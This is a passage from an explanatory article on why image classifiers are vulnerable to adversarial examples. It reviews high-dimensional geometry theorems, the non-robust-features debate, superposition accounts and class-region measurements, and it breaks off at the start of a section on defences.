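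The high figure partly reflects the random starting points, which already vary in every direction. But across 18 networks measured the same way, the number of directions fell as accuracy under attack rose, to about 250 for the most robust network. All 18 take images of the same size, so the number of inputs cannot explain the differences.

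## Does high dimension make them unavoidable?

In 2018 several research groups published theorems that seem to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. The theorems are based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and hold for any classifier, whatever its design. They apply in practice only if photographs and other real inputs meet their assumptions.

### Almost everything is near the equator

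Concentration of measure means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small. The standard example is the surface of a sphere. On a globe of radius 1, the band within 0.1 units of the plane of the equator covers 10% of the surface.

The surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions consists of all lists of $n$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. A point's height above the equator is one of those numbers. In 100 dimensions, the band of points with heights between -0.1 and 0.1 covers about 68% of the surface. In 10,000 dimensions, it covers all but less than one part in $10^{22}$, because each square averages 1/10,000 and a point is therefore typically about 0.01 above or below the equator.

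Any direction can serve as the pole, so almost every point lies near the edge of any given half of the sphere. A short step from almost any point in one half can therefore reach the other. A classical theorem, the isoperimetric inequality, extends this to sets of any shape that cover half the sphere. Of all such sets, a half sphere has the fewest points within a given distance of it.

### A limit for every classifier

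Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used this inequality to limit how many inputs can be safe from an attacker who may move them a distance $e$. Their argument has four steps:

1. Choose a class, say cats, to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. There is always at least one such class.
2. The other labels then cover at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within $e$ of that region cover at least as much as the points within $e$ of a half sphere.
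3. The remaining points are safe, because the classifier labels them as cats and the attacker cannot move them out of the class. They cover at most $0.627 \times \exp(-(n-1)e^2/2)$ of the sphere.
4. Real cats may be more common in the safe region than elsewhere. Let $V$ be the highest density that cats reach anywhere, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. The safe share of cats is then at most

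$$V \times 0.627 \times \exp\left(-\frac{(n-1)\,e^2}{2}\right)$$

For each of the other cats, either the classifier is already wrong or an attacker can make it wrong with a change of at most $e$, measured along the surface. The straight-line and max-norm distances are never larger than the surface distance, so they are also at most $e$.

The table works out the limit for $e$ = 0.05.

| Dimensions | Peak density $V$ | Largest possible safe share |
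|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 10,001 | 1 | 0.0000023 |
| 10,001 | 1,000,000 | 2.3 (no limit at all) |

In the second row, at most about 2.3 cats in a million are safe. In the third row, the formula's upper limit is greater than the whole class, so it is useless. A peak density of a million could mean that all the cats lie in one millionth of the sphere. The safe region may cover up to 2.3 millionths, so the whole class could fit inside it.

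The theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs, partly because of how Shafahi and colleagues define an adversarial example. They count any change of label within the distance $e$, even if the correct label changes too. If the true classes together cover the whole sphere, an altered image of a cat may really have become an image of a dog, and a perfect classifier would correctly label it a dog.

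### From the sphere to pictures

The pixel values of an image run from 0 to 1, so the possible images fill a cube, not the surface of a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar limit there. For a change with Euclidean norm $e$, the safe share is at most

$$U \times \frac{\exp(-\pi e^2)}{2\pi e}$$

where $U$ is the peak density of the class. (The original theorem has a misprint in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected.)

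For a class spread evenly over the cube, $U$ is 1, and a change of size 1 leaves at most 0.7% of inputs safe. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it determines how visible the change is. A change of size 1, spread evenly over the image, shifts each of the 784 values in a digit image by about nine brightness levels, but each of the 150,528 values in a standard colour image by less than one.

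The bound is much weaker for the max norm, which most research uses. For the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, the formula gives a safe share of at most 5, which is again useless because a share cannot exceed 1. A better proof would not fix this, because some classifiers do resist such changes on most inputs. Suppose a classifier looks at a single pixel and gives one label if it is brighter than 0.5 and another if it is darker. A change of 8/255 can alter the label only when that pixel is within 8/255 of the threshold, which is true of about 6% of evenly spread inputs.

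Shafahi and colleagues also considered attackers who can change only $k$ of the $n$ values, but by any amount. The safe share is then at most $2U\exp(-k^2/n)$. For an evenly spread class of standard colour images, changing 1,500 values (1% of them) leaves fewer than one input in a million safe. Real networks can be fooled with far fewer changes. Shamir and colleagues point to an experiment in which changing a single pixel was enough to alter a network's answer for most CIFAR-10 test images.

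A classifier could escape these limits by answering "don't know" over most of the cube and labeling only small regions. An attacker could still disrupt a service by pushing inputs into the "don't know" region, but this would not produce a particular wrong answer. Even if a nearby error exists, finding it may take too much computation.

### Two spheres, one inside the other

Earlier in 2018, Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had studied a task where they knew the right answer for every input. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, they placed a sphere of radius 1 inside a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The classifier had to classify points by which sphere they came from.

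"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres each point lay on. The network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. The paper then attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step so that the right answer never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

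Gilmer and colleagues proved that this distance has a ceiling that depends on the test error. If the model gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A test error of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so in 500 dimensions the nearest error is at most about 0.10 away on average. To double that distance, the developer would have to reduce the test error to about 1 in 600,000.

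The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data and measured both quantities during training. The distances were close to the ceiling for all three designs, which ranged from a very simple network to one with eight layers and 29 million weights. On this task, a network's errors could not be much further away, whatever its design, unless it also made fewer of them.

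The simplest design shows how a model can be almost perfect and still easy to attack. It adds up the squares of a point's 500 coordinates, each multiplied by a weight, and checks whether the total exceeds 1. It makes no errors if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights fell outside that range, yet the researchers estimated its test error at about 1 in $10^{20}$. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so weights that are too high cancel weights that are too low, but an attacker can move a point towards a direction whose weight is wrong.

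The same task also shows that adversarial examples are sometimes avoidable. With an unlimited supply of training points, this simple network learned 500 correct weights and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust solution, which links points closer together than a set distance. Under the theorem, a model with even a small test error cannot be robust, but a model with no error can be.

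However, when the researchers started the simple network with correct weights and trained it further, they could find adversarial examples again after 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling, as it does in ordinary training, while the worst-case loss rose.

### Beyond spheres

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the same reasoning works in any space with concentration of measure. They count an altered input as adversarial only if the model's answer for it is wrong, so their theorem, like that of Gilmer and colleagues, applies only to models that make some mistakes.

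Suppose each input is a record of 10,000 coin tosses, and the model gets 1% of the possible records wrong. The errors are hardest to reach if they are the records with the most heads, meaning at least 5,116. Even then, half of all records are within about 116 changes of an error. So however the errors are arranged, an attacker can make the model fail on 99% of records by changing at most about 230 of the 10,000 tosses.

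In general, the number of changes grows with the square root of the number of features, so it becomes a smaller share of the input as features are added. The theorem holds whatever the features' probabilities, but it requires the features to be independent of one another, and the pixels of a photograph are not. Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether real images have the property their argument requires to later work.

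Their result also shows only that a nearby error exists, not that an attacker can find it. For inputs made of independent features, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gave an attack that finds such an error in a reasonable computing time, unless the model's error rate is negligibly small.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to get closer to real photographs. They assumed that images come from a generator, a program that turns a list of $d$ random numbers into a picture, and that small changes to the numbers make only small changes to the picture. Suppose a change of size 1 to the numbers never changes the picture by more than 1. Then, if no class contains more than half the pictures, a change of size 2 to the picture is enough to alter any classifier's answer for more than 80% of pictures. Such a picture typically has a length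 of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the change is about 20% of that length when $d$ is 100 and 2% when $d$ is 10,000.

The dimension in this argument is the number of independent ways in which pictures vary, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues used a generator with 100 random numbers. They calculated that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by a change of at most 10% of the image's length. A change of only about 0.02% fooled two ordinary networks, and 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. The changes that fooled real networks were therefore 50 to 500 times smaller than the limit, a gap that geometry cannot account for.

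### Errors in random noise

A year later, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, replaced the test error on ordinary images with the error on noisy ones. They added bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to each pixel value and measured how often the model's answer was wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and the model gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error lies at a distance of

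$$\sigma \times \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

With noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance from an image to the nearest error is 0.23 in any number of dimensions. But the total noise grows with dimension, because every additional value adds to it. A typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away from a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 away from a standard colour image. For the standard colour image, a 1% error rate on noisy copies therefore implies an error 167 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

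Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most came close to it. For the well-known panda picture, one network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away from the original picture, and an attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different error only 0.024 away, where the network labelled the picture as an indri, a kind of lemur.

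This is consistent with the finding of Sutton and colleagues that noise up to ten times as large as a successful attack rarely causes errors, because both results follow from the same geometry. If the boundary is flat, noise on a standard colour image must be about 167 times as large as the attack to cause errors even 1% of the time.

A second result from Ford and colleagues does not assume a flat boundary. For any classifier that gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at a noise level of 0.1, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This follows from a version of the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, and it applies to real photographs because the researchers add the noise themselves and so know its distribution. However, the result does not guarantee an error near the clean original.

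A model can become more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate on noisy images. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist small changes got only 78.2% of digits right with noise of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The robust classifier appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help with large ones.

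Where the link does hold, it doesn't explain why the models misclassify noisy pictures that people can still recognise. More training on noise only partly solves this. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images, and it classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new ones.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

The simplest reason to doubt that the theorems settle the matter is that people can see the altered panda is still a panda. If small changes must fool every possible classifier, they must also fool the human eye. Fawzi and colleagues accept that this follows, and conclude that if people do withstand small changes, a smooth generator that takes a very large number of random numbers as input cannot be an accurate model of natural images.

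Real images also occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, which makes the peak density $U$ enormous. Neighbouring pixels in a real image tend to have similar values, whereas a point chosen at random from the cube looks like television static.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the peak density for photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. They fitted a box around the pictures in each class and calculated its volume. For seed photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, the box for the average class took up about $10^{-34{,}900}$ of the cube's volume. Pictures packed into so little space have a peak density so high that the limit for the cube is useless unless the attacker's average squared change to each value exceeds about 0.93. An average of 1 would mean turning every value from black to white or the reverse. Untargeted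 attacks in the same study needed less than 0.001 to fool a network on 90% of pictures.

Each class had only 300 original photographs, which the researchers flipped, rotated and cropped to make more, so the true classes probably take up more room than these boxes. But the estimate would have to be wrong by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude before the theorem applied to small changes.

Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that robust classifiers can exist only if at least one class is confined to a small region. Such data are often called "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who draw on this proof, call them "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Concentration of measure puts nearly every input close to an error, an effect that localized data can escape. Localization is not sufficient for robustness, since two small regions can still touch. The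 classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check this for real photographs.

Shamir and colleagues raise a related objection. Natural pictures of cats may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network labels as cats. If they sit in the middle of that region, they may be far from its boundary even though most of the region is near it. They also note that the theorems show only that an attacker can cause some error, while real attackers can usually choose which one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since extended the theory to targeted attacks, under similar assumptions about how the data are spread. In their experiments, the squared size of the change needed to produce a chosen wrong label was on average about two to four times that needed to produce any wrong label.

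Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested whether errors lie among the data themselves, as they do in the two-sphere task. They used an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. When they restricted the attacker to inputs that the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, so most of the errors had been on inputs that would never occur in that task. Those that remained were mostly hard cases near the true boundary between the classes.

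### What happens as pictures get larger?

Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the data matter more than the dimension. They proved that replacing each pixel of a digit image with a block of identical pixels does not change the fundamental limit on robustness, relative to the image's length as a vector. With 2-by-2 blocks, that length doubles, and so does the change needed to fool every possible classifier. Tanay and Griffin had earlier found the same for a linear classifier.

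Ordinary networks did become much easier to fool when trained on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, and the change needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled. The ordinary networks' extra weakness therefore came from their training.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared two datasets of almost the same dimension. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of photographs, which spreads each class more widely through the cube and lowers its peak density. But they did not measure that density, and the difference could also come from the networks.

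Enlarged digits cannot show what happens with photographs that really are more detailed. In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking large pictures to sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks on the seed, food and AI-generated pictures, using four network designs, each with no defence and with each of three defences. For every network, they found the size of change that fooled it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

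The table shows the most robust network for each size, with their squared changes converted into brightness levels and Euclidean distances.

| Pictures | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Total distance, 64 × 64 | Total distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

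In larger images, a much smaller change per value caused errors, even with the best defence. But the total Euclidean distance to an error grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, so the errors did not move closer in that sense. If the extra pixels had merely repeated the old ones, the total distance would have grown by a factor of 6.25 and the change per value would have stayed the same. If the limit for an evenly filled cube had determined the result, the total distance would have stayed about the same.

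The theorems cannot explain this pattern, because the same study found that the pictures violate the theorems' assumptions. Larger pictures also contain finer detail, and a network may rely on faint features that are easy to disturb. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where the task is to identify which program made each one and the clues are probably subtle.

One of the four designs resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before its network processes it. Without any defence, this design still became easier to fool as the original pictures got larger, and the squared size of the change needed to fool it fell by a factor of 6 to 26. The size of the network's input therefore cannot be the whole cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, from the data and from the design of the networks.

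## Do they come from the data or from the network?

If high dimension does not make adversarial examples unavoidable, they may come from the training images or from the way networks store what they learn. A cause in the data would affect any accurate model trained on the same kind of images. A different network design might remove the problem if the cause is in the network.

### Patterns that people do not use

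*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that pictures contain faint patterns, which it called non-robust features, that predict the label well but that people do not use. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network learns a faint texture as readily as ears or a tail if it predicts the label equally well. An attacker can then reverse the texture without changing the ears or tail.

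In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the attacker's most harmful change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

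Suppose a feature for ears averages 0.9 for dogs and −0.9 for cats, and a feature for texture averages 0.3 and −0.3. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 can lower an average dog's ear feature to 0.4, which still indicates a dog. The same shift lowers its texture feature to −0.2, which indicates a cat, so the texture feature is useful but non-robust.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They used an adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust features. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and altered it until it produced much the same output as the original in the network's second-to-last layer, which supplies the features for the final decision. They then gave the altered picture the original's label. The patterns that the robust network does not use still came from the random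 picture, so they no longer predicted the label.

They then trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the normal test set. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks whose changes have a Euclidean norm of at most 0.25 or 0.5.

| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
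| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified pictures, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Pictures rebuilt with an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4% to 48%. The last row shows that this gain appeared only when a robust network guided the rebuilding. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the pictures did not simply encode one network's weights. But the new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

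### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets in which the non-robust features matched the labels but the visible content did not. They altered each picture by at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network would give it a chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. They chose the labels at random for one set and used the next class in the list for the other, where every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog".

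Networks trained on these pictures still recognised many ordinary ones. A new network trained with random labels got 63.3% of the normal test set right, and one trained with next-class labels got 43.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On larger photographs of animals in nine groups, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The next-class result is more surprising. The training images that look like cats are all labeled "deer", so a network that learned from visible content should label real cats "deer" and score close to zero. Only the perturbation linked the label "deer" to real deer. If it had merely exploited accidental quirks of one network, the new network would have learned nothing about deer from it. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbation must contain patterns that real pictures of deer also contain.

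The same idea would explain transfer. Networks trained on similar pictures should learn similar faint patterns, so an attack that reverses those patterns for one network should affect the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class pictures. Attacks on the original network were most likely to fool the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

### The published objections

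In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several responses. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. A simple classifier limited to ten robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random-label pictures, so such traces explain part of that result. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the figure for the animal photographs; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. After training on the next-class pictures, the classifier scored only 6.81%, below chance, so Goh found no leakage there.

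In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of test pictures right, and had it label the training pictures. A new network trained only on the 18,768 pictures the first one mislabeled, with the wrong labels kept, got 49.7% of the test set right. In another test, a network that reads handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing. A new network trained on those pictures and labels read 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly.

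Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, a process called distillation. On this view, the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues copies what one network has learned into another and provides little evidence about perturbations in particular.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) objects that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping the answers of ten other networks correct. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the attack succeeded on its target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

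Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks. The table compares the results with those of Ilyas and colleagues, who used a different limit and network. A network that learned from the visible content would score well in the last column.

| How the training pictures were altered | Test pictures given their true label | Test pictures given the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, attack on an ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
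| Ilyas and colleagues, attack on a robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, attack that does not transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from the perturbations that did not transfer. Even with the standard attack, Nakkiran got a weaker result than Ilyas and colleagues, and the network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations. The strength of the effect therefore depends on the attack.

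Nakkiran also built a task without any natural weak direction, in which all pictures are nearly black or nearly white. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every value. Nakkiran gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and trained a network on the full set. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify almost every test picture. Tanay and Griffin had similarly blamed overfitting.

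Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that overfitting and other faults can cause adversarial examples. They said they had never claimed that the data were the only cause, only that fixing such faults will not be enough while networks also rely on useful but fragile patterns. They replied to Wallace that passing on useful features is what they had proposed, and pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's pictures matched the first network's answers just as closely but did not pass on its knowledge. This is a good answer to the claim that any trained network's labels would pass on its knowledge, though Wallace's results still make learning from wrong labels look less remarkable.

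### How much data does robustness need?

In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might also come from having too little training data. They analysed a problem with two classes and bell-shaped noise, in which a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input values.

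Suppose each input has 10,000 values, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A learner with one example can use that example's values as the weights of a linear classifier. The classifier gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 new inputs wrong, because the small differences between the classes add up. But its weights are mostly noise, so an attacker can change the answer for a typical input by shifting every value by about 0.25, using the weights to choose the direction of each shift. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, most of the noise cancels and the attacker needs a shift of almost 1. No classifier could withstand much more than that, since a shift of 1 puts a typical input halfway between the classes.

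Ilyas and colleagues consider this compatible with their account. A network trained to ignore non-robust features gets less usable information from each picture, so it should need more pictures. But a shortage of data does not explain the relabelling experiment. An attack on the one-example classifier mostly exploits the noise in its weights, so the altered inputs would contain little information about the attack's target class.

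### Features that share space

Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. ResNet-18, a common image network, chooses among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using a list of 512 numbers. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another in that space, so if the network stores more features than that, some must overlap. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks call this superposition.

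If $h$ is the list of numbers, $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1, then the network's reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

When a network stores features in superposition, its reading of each feature includes interference from the others. Superposition still works well on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once. Suppose feature $j$ has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 others. An ordinary picture that fully activates five of them changes the reading of $j$ by at most 0.25. An attacker who nudges all 200 by 0.1 changes it by 1, as much as feature $j$ itself would at full strength.

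Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this interference is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They built toy networks that had to squeeze 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. The rarer each feature was in the training data, the more features a network stored, and networks that stored more were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both the networks' vulnerability and their superposition.

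The number of stored features did not fully explain the networks' vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. For ResNet-18 they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features. The outputs of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but the measure is indirect. They also found that a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the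 last stage from 126 to 351, as would be expected if attacks work through many overlapping features.

### Sufficient, but is it necessary?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first posted in October 2025, tested the mechanism on a task where they could calculate the best attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the true class and the attacker's class, the best small Euclidean change is proportional to

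$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Gradient-based attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random directions score 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the features no longer had to overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Superposition therefore caused the weakness in this task.

Results on the same task suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when evidence for the different classes appeared independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With evidence strongly correlated in a fixed pattern, they arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

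The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had only two numbers to represent the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. Both figures come from successful attacks, so attacks still worked when overlaps in that layer explained little about them. Earlier layers may also store features in superposition, but the main experiments did not measure this. The researchers therefore say that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but do not claim that it is necessary.

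Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against the simplest version of the theory. They estimated how many features a layer uses by measuring how evenly its activity is spread over the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. If superposition were the cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce this number. It did when the task was hard for the size of the network, but on easy tasks with large networks, it increased the number while still improving robustness.

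Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, linked the two accounts by arguing that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. At all four levels of rarity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. An ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those levels.

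The result is neat largely because of the experiment's design. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, whose values never exceeded 0.2. Elimadi set the size of the attack at a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which was enough to swamp any weak feature. The network also had to copy its input rather than classify it, so no feature was useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense of helping to predict a label. The experiment shows how the two accounts could fit together, but not that they do so in networks trained on photographs.

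### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the network's outputs instead of its internal features. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images it confidently assigns to that class, and sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient.

To count the independent directions in which the samples vary, they used the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, this is

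$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere gives a value of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance. This measure gave about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs.

A separate method estimates the number of dimensions by comparing each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second nearest. In many dimensions the two distances are almost equal. This method gave about 20 dimensions for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's samples. Salvatore and colleagues treat 500 as a lower limit because even a million samples are too few to fill such a large space.

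The pattern was similar for larger images. A standard ImageNet network scored over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which matches pictures to text, scored over 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that these huge regions cause adversarial examples, because almost every picture lies close to one. If they are right, more robust networks should have smaller regions, and their 18 CIFAR-10 networks did show that trend. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the regions had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class, and the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for horses, dogs and deer had only 140, 133 and 80 dimensions, and the samples for those classes were recognisable.

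The regions of robust networks were also further from a random starting image. The squared Euclidean distance was close to zero for the networks whose regions had the most dimensions and about 600 for those whose regions had the fewest, compared with about 512 between two random images.

This correlation does not show that large regions cause the weakness. Adversarial training could both make a network robust and shrink its regions, without either change causing the other. The only direct argument for a cause is a calculation for a region shaped like a simple ellipsoid, which gets closer to a random point as dimensions are added. A stronger test would be to shrink the regions in some other way and see whether robustness improved.

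Part of the correlation may also come from the sampling method. A million images of pure random noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. Such small changes are enough to get a confident label from that network that the samples are still essentially noise when the search stops. A robust network needs larger changes, which leave more structure in the image. The number of dimensions therefore partly measures how easily small changes alter a network's output, which robust accuracy also measures. The large regions are real, since the network does confidently label all those noisy images as cats, but they may be another sign of the weakness rather than its source.

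### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about transfer and about what would cure the weakness.

| Account | Transfer | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Common, because networks learn the same faint patterns from similar pictures | Prevent networks from using those patterns |
| Too few examples | Rare between networks trained on different examples | Train on many more examples |
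| Superposition | Common when similar data lead networks to arrange features alike | Store fewer features or give the network more room |
| Oversized class regions | No clear prediction | Shrink the regions |

Transfer suggests that a shortage of data is not the whole explanation. In the example with 10,000 values, an attack on one single-example classifier would have only about 4% as much effect on a classifier built from a different example. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks with no training images in common. Non-robust features and superposition can both explain this, and both explanations trace it to the data, but they differ over what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues consider a pattern fragile if a small change to the picture can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another,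 depending on which other features overlap with it.

Both accounts also suggest that making a network robust may make it perform worse. A network that ignores faint but useful patterns may lose accuracy, though Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task where a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Gorton and Lewis expect a trade-off if superposition is the main cause, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. Both losses occurred in Elimadi's toy network, which became robust by giving up 70 of its 100 features.

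## What can defenders do?

A defender can make the model harder to fool, or accept that attackers will sometimes fool it and protect the system around it. Researchers have concentrated on the first approach. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) report that all 31 defences against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, either strengthen the model or filter its inputs.

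### Training on attacks

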